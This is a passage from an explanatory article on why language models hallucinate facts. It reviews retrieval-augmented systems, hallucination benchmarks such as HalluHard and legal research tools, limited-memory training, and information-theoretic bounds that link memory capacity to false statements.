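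Training needed only questions and answers, not labels for the right passage. Giving more weight to passages that make the correct answer more probable raises that answer's total probability, so training gradually improves the search as well as the reading. The finished system matched the reference answer on 44.5 per cent of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. T5, a model that answered from memory, reached 34.5 per cent with about 18 times as many trainable parameters.

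A further experiment confirmed that the facts came from outside the model. Lewis and colleagues asked the system about 82 political offices whose holders had changed between 2016 and 2018, using Wikipedia from each year in turn. It named about 70 per cent of the holders correctly when Wikipedia came from the year being asked about, and 12 per cent or fewer when it came from the other year. Replacing the documents had updated the answers without any retraining.

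Other researchers brought in outside text at a different point. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, stored a vector for every position in the training text, together with the word that came next. Their system, kNN-LM, finds the stored positions that most resemble the current one and mixes their next words into the model's own prediction:

$$p(y \mid x) = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x).$$

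This reduced perplexity on a Wikipedia test from 18.65 to 16.12 with no further training. But the model never takes the retrieved text as input. The stored positions closest to "Colin Merivale was born on" may come from sentences about other people and so contribute those people's birthdays.

*Improving Language Models by Retrieving from Trillions of Tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) describes RETRO, a DeepMind system that reads retrieved text as it makes predictions. RETRO divides text into chunks of 64 tokens, fetches passages similar to each chunk and feeds them into the network to help predict the next chunk. With a database of two trillion tokens, RETRO performed comparably to GPT-3 on a large collection of text, despite having 25 times fewer parameters. Outside text can therefore do a good deal of what parameters do in predicting words, although better prediction does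 not guarantee true statements.

Most current assistants simply put several passages into the prompt together, with no weighted average, and the model has to work out which one is about the right Merivale. Many also write their own search queries and search again if the first results look poor.

### What retrieval fixed, and what it left

Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) provided the early evidence on hallucination itself, in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*. They compared chatbots that answered from memory with chatbots that first fetched Wikipedia passages. Human raters found invented knowledge in roughly two thirds of the replies from a model without retrieval, but in about a fifth or fewer of the replies from models with it. The gains also carried over to topics outside the training conversations. Ratings for consistency and engagement stayed broadly comparable,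 so for these small models, retrieval removed a large part of the hallucination without much harm to the conversation.

The errors that remain have two sources. The search may miss, returning nothing that answers the question, and the model may answer anyway. Or the search may succeed and the model may misuse the text. If $m$ is the share of questions on which the search misses, $a$ the chance of a false answer after a miss, and $u$ the chance of a false answer despite an adequate passage, the hallucination rate over all questions is

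$$H = m\,a + (1-m)\,u.$$

Take some purely illustrative numbers: the search misses 10 per cent of the time, the model then answers falsely 60 per cent of the time, and it misuses 5 per cent of the adequate passages. The rate is

$$0.10 \times 0.60 + 0.90 \times 0.05 = 10.5\%.$$

More than half of these false answers come from the 10 per cent of questions where the search failed. A search engine that failed half as often would reduce the rate to 7.75 per cent. With the same search engine, a model that answered falsely after only 10 per cent of failed searches would reduce it to 5.5 per cent, though it would have to leave more questions unanswered. Even a perfect search would leave 5 per cent, because the model would still misread some of the results.

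*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied the first kind of error. It calls a set of retrieved passages sufficient if it contains everything needed for a definite answer to the question. Large models such as Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did well with sufficient passages, but with insufficient ones they often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining. Gemma, a smaller model from Google, answered wrongly 10.2 per cent of the time with no passages and 66.1 per cent of the time with insufficient ones, apparently because it was more likely to attempt an answer when given a document, even an irrelevant or incomplete one.

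Forbidding the model to answer unless the passages are sufficient would also prevent some correct answers, because models often fill a gap in the documents correctly from their parameters. Lewis and colleagues' system answered 11.8 per cent of Natural Questions correctly when none of the passages it had retrieved contained the answer. Joren and colleagues therefore combined an automatic judgement of sufficiency with the model's confidence to decide when it should abstain. This increased the proportion of given answers that were correct by 2 to 10 per cent, which is useful but far from a complete solution.

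Commercial products have the same problems. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 questions. The tools retrieve from large collections of cases and statutes. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was false or if it wrongly claimed that a source supported it. The tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 per cent of questions, compared with 43 per cent for GPT-4, which had no legal database. The improvement was much smaller than customers had reason to expect, because some of the vendors had advertised their products as avoiding hallucinations.

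Their examples don't always fit neatly into the two kinds of error. One tool applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The case exists, concerns the right subject and supports the statement, but it is no longer the law. Another tool was asked why Justice Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell*, the decision on same-sex marriage. She had joined the majority, but instead of correcting the question, the tool accepted the mistake and added further false details.

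### Real sources, unsupported claims

Models with web search now make few errors on easy questions. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking reaches 95.1 per cent accuracy on SimpleQA with web search. An estimated 3 per cent or so of the test's questions are faulty, which leaves little room for higher scores, so Fan and colleagues built a harder test.

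The benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from Magesh and colleagues. After each answer, a second language model playing the user writes a follow-up question, and the conversation runs for three turns. The tested model must cite a source for its factual claims. An automatic judge then picks out individual claims, fetches the full text of the cited source, including PDFs, and checks whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination.

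The table shows the percentage of checked claims that were hallucinated for the first three subjects, and the percentage of responses containing a hallucination for coding, where one invented package or function is enough for a response to count. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions for each of the first three subjects and all 200 for coding.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
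|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved the average for Claude Opus 4.5 to 30.2 per cent, and no configuration in the paper did better. But with search, Opus did slightly worse on coding and GPT-5.2-thinking slightly worse on legal questions. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* contrasted the results with a claim by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that language models no longer hallucinate.

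A true statement fails the test if the cited source doesn't contain it, so a rate of 30 per cent does not mean that 30 per cent of the claims were false. The test is especially harsh on models without search, which have to reproduce the details of papers and guidelines from memory and attribute each detail to the right document.

On the research questions, 38.6 per cent of Opus's claims without search had a reference that was wrong or did not exist, compared with 7.0 per cent with search. A claim also counts as a hallucination if it cites a real source that does not support it. Subtracting these figures from the total hallucination rates gives the share of claims with only that second fault. The last two columns below come from this subtraction.

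| Model, research questions | Bad reference | Real reference, unsupported claim | Unsupported share of claims with a real reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 49% |

Search eliminated most invented references for both models. But it barely changed the share of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims that cited a real source that didn't support them, partly because claims that would have had an invented reference without search now had a real one that still didn't support them. Checking only whether the cited paper exists would miss nearly nine in ten of that model's remaining hallucinations.

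Many of these errors may come from not reading the source at all, rather than from reading it carelessly (the second kind of error). Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, and the models could not open PDF files from the links they found. They may have had only a title or a short extract, and filled in the rest. This is closer to what Joren and colleagues found with insufficient passages. It may also explain part of the gap between the two models. Claude cited encyclopaedic pages more often, while GPT cited more research papers, so Claude's sources may have been easier to open. If so, better tools for fetching documents would remove some of these errors without any change to the model.

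The judge is a language model and makes mistakes. On about 120 claims, its verdicts on whether a source supported the claim matched the consensus of two human annotators 87.9 per cent of the time. The annotators agreed with each other 92.5 per cent of the time. Small differences, such as the two points by which search made GPT-5.2-thinking worse on legal questions, therefore mean little, but judging errors of this size can hardly explain a drop from 84 to 30 per cent.

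In the three subjects that required citations, hallucination rates tended to rise from turn to turn. Between 3 and 20 per cent of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared in later ones, similar to how GPT-4 justified its first wrong answers in experiments by Zhang and colleagues. In coding, the rate fell over the conversation, and Fan and colleagues suggest this is because the requests became narrower. A request to fix one line leaves less room for invented functions than a request to build a whole program.

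Fan and colleagues also asked models 350 short questions to find out when they abstain. Some questions were about real but obscure items, such as research papers with fewer than 50 citations and works by little-known artists in local galleries. Others were about papers and artworks that did not exist. The models tended to decline questions about the invented items, but were more likely to give false answers about the obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training text contains enough traces of an obscure item to make guessing worthwhile, but too few for the model to answer correctly.

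On this account, a model is most likely to give a false birthday for Merivale if he is slightly known. It may decline a question about a complete stranger, but it may produce a date if his name appeared in two parish newsletters in its training data. Retrieval would help with such questions, provided that the model, or the software around it, starts a search instead of relying on the little the model learned in training. Fan and colleagues consider niche facts the harder of the remaining problems because new ones keep appearing. That is a serious obstacle for a model that must store facts, but a smaller one for a search engine that indexes new pages every day.

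### Training a model not to memorise

In all these systems, developers add documents to a model that has already memorised many facts. When the model answers correctly, it is hard to tell whether the answer came from the document or the parameters, and when the two disagree, the model may follow either. A cleaner test would keep the facts out of the parameters from the start and check whether the model's language ability gets worse.

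Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, tried this with small models trained on Wikipedia. They first used a language model to mark specific facts in the training text and insert a database query before each one. A sentence about Merivale would begin "Colin Merivale was born on" and continue with a query for the pair "Colin Merivale, date of birth", the value the database returns, and the rest of the sentence. They stored the facts in a database as triples of subject, relation and value.

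The essential change is in the loss. If $V$ is the set of positions that hold values returned by the database, the model trains on

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t \notin V} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

The returned date still appears in the text the model reads, but training doesn't reward the model for predicting it. Training rewards the model for querying the database at the right moment, naming the right subject and relation, and continuing the sentence sensibly after the value. In use, the model writes a query, and the software pauses generation, fetches the value and inserts it before the model continues. Someone can correct or delete a fact by editing the database.

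These models had lower perplexity than standard models on Wikipedia text that was not in the training data. Some of that improvement comes from how perplexity is calculated, as the exponential of the average loss per token. In an invented ten-token sentence, nine tokens might each have a loss of 2 and the tenth, a stranger's birthday, a loss of 5.9. The average loss is then 2.39 and the perplexity about 10.9. If a database supplies the birthday and its loss falls to zero, the average is 1.8 and the perplexity about 6.0, though the model predicts the other nine tokens no better than before.

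The main comparison also excludes query tokens, and one version assumes that every query is perfect and returns the correct value. This favours the database model, because the standard model doesn't have to write queries. A normalised version accounts for the queries, and the database model still gave higher probabilities to both the queries and the surrounding text. That is better evidence for the claim that looking facts up is easier to learn than memorising them. The claim makes sense for arbitrary facts, since the same query pattern, a name and "date of birth", works for millions of people.

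The researchers tested factual accuracy in two ways. FActScore measures the share of individual claims in model-written biographies that Wikipedia supports, and T-REx tests whether a model can complete factual statements. The database models were competitive with considerably larger models that relied on memory. The conditions favoured the database models, because their database and the reference for the biographies both came from Wikipedia. Questions about people whom Wikipedia does not mention would have been a harder test.

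On five standard tests of language understanding, the models performed about as well as ordinary models of the same kind. This result is less striking, but it matters most for generalisation, because keeping a large number of specific facts out of the parameters had not made the models worse at language. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* treats it as a sanity check, which seems about right given that the largest model had fewer than 400 million parameters. Ordinary models of that size are already weak at many tasks, so a large model might lose abilities that these small ones never had.

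In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at Cornell University develop the approach further by replacing the written queries with continuous ones. The model produces a vector, as in Lewis and colleagues' search, and the software returns the closest entry in the knowledge base. Requests therefore no longer have to name a subject and a relation. A single training process shapes the model, the knowledge base and the search method, and the model learns to copy what the search returns instead of memorising it.

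Feldman and colleagues report that their 360-million-parameter model has lower perplexity than models trained on 40 times more data. On SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, it performed about as well as GPT-4o mini and better than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers normally use that test to measure what a model can answer from its parameters, but here the small model could look facts up while the much larger ones relied on memory. The result suggests that a system can answer many questions about specific facts without the enormous number of parameters developers have used to store them, though it doesn't show that the small model is a better assistant. Guo and Li's theory also leads them to expect that fewer parameters could be enough, because limited memory stops being the constraint once facts can be stored outside the model.

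A database does not remove the first kind of error, however. If it has no entry for Merivale, the model can still make up a plausible date to complete the sentence, because it has learned what dates look like. But software can detect when a query finds no close match, and can then insert "unknown" or stop the sentence. When a model relies on memorised facts, there is no separate lookup step whose failure software could detect.

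### What has to stay inside

Some knowledge has to remain in the model because it is needed to use the facts the model looks up. Suppose Merivale's obituary gives no birthday but mentions that he died on 11 May, a day short of his eightieth birthday. Working out the date requires knowing what "a day short of" means and which day follows 11 May. The model could look these up too, but it would need further knowledge to interpret what it found. Harnad's learner with a Chinese-Chinese dictionary had the same difficulty.

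Good queries also depend on knowledge. A lawyer who reads *Casey* knows that courts overrule earlier decisions and checks whether this one still stands. A model that hasn't learned to do this won't make the check, even with the later decision in its database. Similarly, the missing premise in the car-wash question is so obvious that few people write it down, and a model that overlooks it won't search for it.

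Lewis and colleagues found a small example of their system using both kinds of memory. When it wrote a quiz question about Ernest Hemingway, it relied on one retrieved passage to begin the title *The Sun Also Rises* and on another to begin *A Farewell to Arms*. After the first word or so of each title, no passage mattered much more than the others, and the model finished the title from its parameters. Looking up every such phrase would be slow and would add little accuracy on titles that appear thousands of times in the training text.

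Most of the knowledge in these examples, such as idioms, calendars and legal habits, follows patterns that a model can generalise. Arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, catalogue numbers and the details of little-cited papers, are the easiest to put in a database. To that extent, dividing knowledge between the model and a database suits a developer who wants generalisation without hallucination, because the facts a model is most likely to get wrong when it stores them in its parameters are also the ones it needs least to read fluently.

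Names are an awkward exception because a model may need to store the fact that "Bunny Merivale", "Canon C. J. Merivale" and "the late vicar of St Anne's" are the same man before it can look up the right record, even though that fact is as arbitrary as his birthday. Vector search can match some of these names if the documents use them in similar contexts. Otherwise, the system may accurately copy the cricketer's birthday from a genuine source and return it instead.

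## Does compression force false statements? (from 2023)

A language model is far smaller than the text it trains on, so its parameters can't store every detail. It isn't obvious why this loss should lead to false statements, since a program that has lost a birthday could instead output that the date is unknown. The idea that compression causes hallucination reached a wide audience in 2023 through a magazine essay that used a photocopier as an example.

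### A copier that changed the numbers

In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, Chiang (2023) describes how workers at a German construction company copied the floor plan of a house in 2013. The three rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy labelled all three 14.13. The Xerox machine used lossy compression, which saves space by discarding detail, and it had stored only one label because the three looked alike. The wrong numbers were legible, so nothing on the page showed that detail was missing.

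Chiang then asked readers to imagine that they are about to lose the internet forever and want to save its text on a server with 1 per cent of the space needed. An exact copy won't fit, so they write a program that compresses the text by storing statistical regularities. He compared ChatGPT to the compressed copy and its hallucinations to the copier's wrong labels. He argued that if a program rebuilds text after discarding 99 per cent of it, we should expect it to make up a good deal.

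*Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a post on a computer science blog, objected a week later that a JPEG is meant to recreate one particular picture, while a chatbot doesn't need to recreate any particular text. Any one of the many good ways to write a Wikipedia article on a subject is enough. On this view, training takes the randomness out of human writing, as a factory takes the water out of orange juice, and the chatbot adds randomness back when it generates text.

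This account works well for wording but fails for arbitrary facts. A thousand obituaries of Colin Merivale could differ in every sentence and would still need the same date of birth. If training treats the date as part of the randomness, the software adds back a random date. In a related comment under the post, a reader said that the original picture in Chiang's analogy is the knowledge in the text, not its exact words.

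The analogy still doesn't explain why a lossy memory would invent a date instead of leaving it out. Guo and Li make the same criticism of earlier explanations based on compression. A memory that is too small would be expected to forget facts, so confident invention needs a separate explanation.

### Why prediction is compression

The link between prediction and compression is more than an analogy. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, used language models to compress files without losing anything. Their method, arithmetic coding, starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the token that actually comes next, divides that part in the same way, and continues to the end of the text. The width of the final interval is the product of all the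 probabilities. Picking out a number inside an interval of width $w$ takes about $-\log_2 w$ bits, so the length of the compressed file is

$$L \approx -\log_2 \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p(x_i \mid x_{<i}).$$

The right-hand side is the cross-entropy loss from pretraining, summed over the text and measured in bits, so lowering the loss is the same task as shortening the file. Recent work on compression, such as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), still starts from this identity.

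Delétang and colleagues also argue that a model that compresses well generalises well, and their results partly support this. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model trained mainly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4 per cent of their original size, compared with 58.5 per cent for PNG, a format designed for images. It compressed recorded speech to 16.4 per cent, compared with 30.3 per cent for the audio format FLAC.

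Random data can't be compressed because it has no patterns to exploit. Meta's openly released model Llama 2 compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9 per cent of its original size, but a gigabyte of random data grew to 103.2 per cent. Strangers' birthdays have no patterns either. If all 365 dates are equally likely, each birthday takes 8.5 bits on average to store, however good the predictor is. This is the loss of 5.9 from the birthday example, converted from natural logarithms to bits.

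So far the compression is lossless and produces no false statements. But recovering the text takes both the model and the compressed file, and a chatbot has only the model. The 8.5 bits that single out Merivale's birthday are in the file unless training has put them into the parameters. Whether models must make things up therefore depends on how much the parameters can hold on their own, and doesn't follow from the claim that "language modelling is compression".

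The parameters take up space too. Delétang and colleagues stored each one in two bytes, which makes the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 about 14 gigabytes. When they counted the model as part of the compressed Wikipedia file, the total was about 14 times the size of the original. With a 3.2-million-parameter model, the total was 17.7 per cent of the original size, because the parameters added almost nothing. Extra parameters save space overall only if there is enough text for the space they save to exceed the space they take up.

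### How much the parameters hold

In *Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found that language models store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Morris and colleagues put the figure at about 3.6 bits for GPT-style models in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025). At 2 bits per parameter, a birthday takes a little over four parameters, so a model with a billion parameters could hold some 235 million birthdays if it stored nothing else and needed no parameters for the names.

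Real models have to store much more than birthdays. Guo and Li divide what a model can learn into structure $\Theta$, such as grammar and logical rules, and random facts $\mathcal{K}$. If $W$ stands for the trained parameters and $I$ for the number of bits they carry about something, then

$$I(W;\mathcal{K}) \le I(W;\Theta,\mathcal{K}) - I(W;\Theta).$$

A model can store facts only in the capacity left over after storing structure. Models tend to learn structure first, because grammar affects every sentence and a stranger's birthday affects only one. Generalisation could therefore directly reduce accuracy, since the patterns that let a model handle new sentences take up space that facts could use.

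An experiment by Pan, Wang and Li (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, fits this picture. They trained models on 400,000 profiles of invented people. According to Guo and Li's summary, the largest model, with about 253 million parameters, was right only about 40 per cent of the time about people who appeared four times in training. A model with 7.2 million parameters was wrong about nearly all of them. It had learned the form of a profile but very few of the facts, and it wrote grammatical profiles with false details.

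Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) shows why a model can generalise worse if it keeps only the patterns and gives up on rare examples. The argument concerns long-tailed data, in which a large share of all cases belongs to categories that are individually rare. Suppose a program learns to name birds from photographs, and half of all photographs show species that appear only once in the training set. With only one photograph labelled as a smew, the program can't tell whether the label is a mistake or the only example of a real species. If it ignores the photograph, it will fail on every later smew. Rare species make up half of all future photographs, so ignoring single examples greatly reduces accuracy. To come close to the best possible accuracy, the program has to memorise single examples, including some that turn out to be useless.

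Memorising one photograph of a smew helps with new photographs of the species, while memorising Merivale's birthday helps only with questions about him, but both take up memory. Guo and Li add that regularisation, a family of training techniques that discourage a model from fitting the details of its data, filters out noise but also removes rare facts that follow no pattern. A model that has to generalise therefore needs memory for both patterns and exceptions, and may have little left for facts like birthdays.

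### What it costs to reject a false claim

Guo and Li's theorem describes how an ideal memory uses a given amount of space. They imagine a set of $u$ plausible claims, such as every combination of a name and a date. A random selection of $n$ of these are facts, and the model has seen all of them in training. The rest are non-facts. The model only has to recognise the claims it saw in training, so it never has to guess about something it hasn't seen, and it can reject any claim.

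Computer scientists call this kind of memory a filter. A filter saves space by sometimes accepting an item that isn't on the list. Suppose it accepts every fact and a share $\varepsilon$ of the non-facts. If facts are rare among plausible claims, it accepts about $\varepsilon u$ claims in total. The same memory contents would serve equally well for any list of $n$ facts that lies within those accepted claims. The number of different memory contents needed to cover all possible lists is therefore at least

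$$\binom{u}{n} \bigg/ \binom{\varepsilon u}{n} \approx \left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{n},$$

and telling that many apart takes $n \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits. Accepting 1 per cent of non-facts costs $\log_2 100 = 6.64$ bits per fact. Ten million facts need about 66 million bits, or 33 million parameters at 2 bits each.

This bound dates from 1978. Guo and Li extend it to models that give each claim a confidence score between 0 and 1. Let $\mu_K$ be the distribution of scores that the model gives to facts and $\mu_N$ the distribution it gives to non-facts. When facts are rare, the minimum memory is approximately

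$$n \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\mu_K \,\|\, \mu_N), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\mu_K \,\|\, \mu_N) = \sum_x \mu_K(x)\,\log_2\frac{\mu_K(x)}{\mu_N(x)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the distribution of scores for facts departs from the distribution for other claims. A model with no memory of the facts must score them like any other claim, so the divergence is zero. Every bit of memory is used to make the scores of facts differ from those of other claims.

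The formula also gives the price when the model forgets some facts. If it accepts 80 per cent of facts and 1 per cent of non-facts, the cost per fact is

$$0.8\,\log_2\frac{0.8}{0.01} + 0.2\,\log_2\frac{0.2}{0.99} \approx 4.60 \text{ bits}.$$

Forgetting a fifth of the facts saves about two bits per fact. A developer could instead keep the memory size fixed and use the saving to reject more false claims. The table applies the formula to three memory sizes and gives the share of non-facts that an ideal memory would accept.

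| Memory per fact | No facts forgotten | 20% forgotten | 50% forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.32 bits | 10% | 3.0% | 0.25% |
| 6.64 bits | 1% | 0.17% | 0.0025% |
| 9.97 bits | 0.1% | 0.0095% | 0.000025% |

Limited memory therefore does not determine the rate of false statements. With 6.64 bits of memory per fact, a model can reduce the share of false claims it accepts from one in 100 to one in 40,000 by forgetting half of the facts it was taught.

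### Why training prefers invention to forgetting

Guo and Li's explanation for confident falsehoods depends on the loss function used in training. They use log-loss, which is $-\ln \hat{x}$ when the model gives a fact the score $\hat{x}$, and $-\ln(1-\hat{x})$ when it gives a non-fact that score. A fact with a score of zero would make the loss infinite, so the model must give every fact a score above zero to keep the loss finite.

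They prove that there is only one best solution for a given amount of memory. It gives every fact the same high score $x^*$. It gives most non-facts a score of zero and the remaining share, $q^*$, exactly the same score as the facts. The memory needed per fact is

$$b = \log_2\frac{1}{q^*}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q^* = 2^{-b}.$$

With one bit per fact, half of all non-facts look like facts. Each further bit halves that share.

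A small calculation shows why forgetting facts gives a higher loss. Suppose the model has one bit of memory per fact, and the total loss is the average loss on facts plus the average loss on non-facts. The best solution gives all facts and half the non-facts a score of 2/3, for a total loss of about 0.95. If the model instead uses the same memory to recognise only half of the facts, it can avoid giving the high score to 93 per cent of non-facts. But the forgotten facts must share a score with those non-facts, and any shared score is too low for the facts or too high for the non-facts. The best total loss is then about 1.13.

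No confidence threshold can repair the optimal solution. A true birthday and a wrongly accepted one have the same score, so a threshold that rejects the second also rejects the first. Changing the relative weight of facts and non-facts in the loss doesn't help either if the memory stays the same, because $q^*$ depends only on $b$. To reach the right-hand columns of the table, a developer would have to replace plain log-loss with a training objective that limits the penalty for forgetting a fact. So the theorem supports a narrower claim than the title of Guo and Li's paper suggests. It shows that a model with too little memory must forget some facts or accept some non-facts, and that minimising log-loss leads it to accept non-facts.

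### Random strings and book numbers

Guo and Li tested the prediction on small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. The "facts" were 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. At each training step, a network received all the facts and an equal number of new random strings, and it learned to score the facts high and the new strings low. The main network had as many parameters as there were facts.

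Most non-facts scored near zero, but a visible group scored as high as the facts. The measured divergence was about 12 per cent above the theoretical minimum for the errors the network made, and the network stored close to 2 bits per parameter, in agreement with Allen-Zhu and Li. In one run with equal weight on facts and non-facts, the minimum was 1.61 bits per fact, which corresponds to accepting about a third of non-facts. Putting four times as much weight on facts reduced the minimum to 1.31 bits, which corresponds to accepting about 40 per cent. The weighting changes how much memory training devotes to the list, and Guo and Li advise developers to emphasise rejecting non-facts.

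In a second set of experiments, a pretrained language model, Qwen3.5-2B, learned 10,000 facts through LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The facts were random 13-digit numbers in some runs and real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books, in others. The false ISBNs had genuine opening digits and a valid final check digit. All twelve runs were 14 to 22 per cent above the theoretical minimum. Pretraining made learning faster but did not improve the trade-off between memory and errors, even for ISBNs, whose general format had probably appeared in the pretraining data.

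The added parameters stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits each, roughly a tenth of what those in the small networks stored. In one ISBN run, the model stored about 3.4 bits per fact. Even an ideal memory of that size would accept 9 per cent of false ISBNs if it forgot none of the real ones. The two billion original parameters did not help, because training could not change them. A parameter count can therefore greatly overstate the memory available for a particular set of facts.

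The experiments are good evidence that trained networks come close to the predicted optimum on this task. They are weaker evidence about chatbots, because every network received false claims labelled as false. Pretraining text rarely labels false claims, such as wrong birthdays, in this way. A base model also produces text instead of scoring claims, so a separate argument is needed to link the claims it would accept to those it would write.

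### How far the theorem reaches

Guo and Li's claim that eliminating false statements would take infinite memory holds only when the set of plausible claims grows without limit. For any finite set, a model can store the exact list of facts in finite memory. If n facts are rare among u plausible claims, this takes about $\log_2(u/n) + 1.44$ bits per fact. There are $26^{15}$ possible strings of 15 letters, so exact storage in the main experiment would take about 58 bits per stored string. An appendix gives a different ratio, with facts making up about 0.3 per cent of possible strings, which would mean about five million possible strings and about 10 bits per stored string. The networks had less than 2 bits per string, well short of either figure.

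Near-perfect accuracy also takes little space, because the space needed grows only logarithmically as the error rate falls. Accepting only one non-fact in a million takes 20 bits per fact, so ten million facts need 200 million bits, or 100 million parameters at 2 bits each. Many current models have hundreds of billions of parameters. On these figures, lack of space would not by itself explain why a large model gets well-documented facts wrong. Either training gives random facts a small share of the space, as Guo and Li argue, or something other than capacity is the cause.

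A low error rate per claim can still be too high for a question with many possible answers. At 1 per cent, a model that has learned a person's birthday also accepts about 3.6 of the 364 wrong dates. The accepted dates all have the same score, so if the model picks one at random, it is right only about 27 per cent of the time. For Merivale, whose birthday is on no list, the model has about a 97 per cent chance of accepting at least one date.

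A model needs fewer bits per person if it stores each birthday as an answer instead of checking all 365 possible dates separately. The date takes 8.5 bits, and recognising whether someone is on the list takes another 6.64 bits if the model has a 1 per cent chance of mistaking a stranger for someone on it. With this total of about 15 bits per person, an ideal memory would give the right date for everyone on the list and hallucinate one for about one stranger in a hundred.

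The theorem covers only random facts. It does not limit what a model can say correctly about arithmetic, grammar or anything else that follows a rule, because a rule takes the same space however many cases it covers. The theorem also assumes that the model saw every fact it has to recognise. Kalai and colleagues derive a separate minimum error for facts a base model has barely or never seen, and that error would remain even if memory were unlimited. Looking facts up in an outside database removes the memory limit, but the search may fail.

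### Facts that a model has seen and still gets wrong

Guo and Li's model may answer no. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, study a model that must always give an answer. There are $N$ possible questions, each with one of $K$ answers assigned at random. The model sees the answers to $M$ questions, stores what it has learned in $B$ bits, and then faces a question drawn from all $N$. If $c = M/N$ is the share of questions whose answers the model saw, they prove that its error rate is at least

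$$c\,\delta^\star(B/M) + (1-c)\,\frac{K-1}{K}.$$

The term on the right covers questions whose answers the model never saw, where it can only guess. The other term covers answers it did see. There, $\delta^\star(r)$ is the lowest possible error rate when the model has $r$ bits for each answer, and it comes from a standard formula in information theory. An error rate of $D$ requires

$$R_K(D) = \log_2 K - h(D) - D\log_2(K-1)$$

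bits per answer, where $h(D) = -D\log_2 D - (1-D)\log_2(1-D)$. With ten possible answers, perfect recall takes 3.32 bits.

In one of their examples, a model has 160 bits of memory for 5,000 questions, each with ten possible answers. That is enough to store 48 answers perfectly. If the model does this and guesses the rest, it gets 89.1 per cent of all questions wrong. If it spreads the same 160 bits over 2,000 answers, it gets 78.7 per cent of those wrong, but its error over all questions drops to 85.5 per cent. A model judged by its average score therefore does better with a vague memory of many facts than with an exact memory of a few. This resembles Guo and Li's result under log-loss, where the measure of success also favours a memory that cannot be trusted on any single fact.

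Wang and colleagues then taught real models invented facts, each pairing a random name with a digit from 0 to 9. They again used LoRA and varied its rank, which sets how many parameters it adds. The table shows Qwen3-8B's error rate on facts it had been taught, compared with the 90 per cent expected from guessing.

| Facts taught | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
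| 2,048 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 8,192 | 70.4% | 38.2% | 10.5% |
| 28,672 | 88.4% | 86.2% | 71.2% |

Errors increased with the number of facts, but using more added parameters delayed the increase. Qwen3-32B and two other models followed the same pattern at rank 16. Every fact in the table was in the training data, so missing information can't explain the errors.

A fixed limit on memory can't be the whole explanation either. Not counting lucky guesses, the rank-16 model had learned about 4,700 of the 8,192 facts but only about 1,200 of the 28,672. A model that can store 4,700 facts should not store fewer because it was trained on more, and the number would keep rising under Wang and colleagues' own bound. They mention interference between facts as one possible cause, note that the training procedure also affects how much a model can store, and warn against treating the rank as a measure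 of bits. The probes show that models can become overloaded, but the errors at the highest loads probably reflect how training handled the extra facts more than how many bits would fit.

After being taught 8,192 facts, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was wrong on 33.4 per cent of direct questions, 57.1 per cent of paraphrased ones and 62.6 per cent of questions that described the relation in other words. For names it had never been taught, it was wrong 89.7 per cent of the time, roughly what guessing would give. The model can therefore get a single test question wrong even when it would recall the fact if asked differently.

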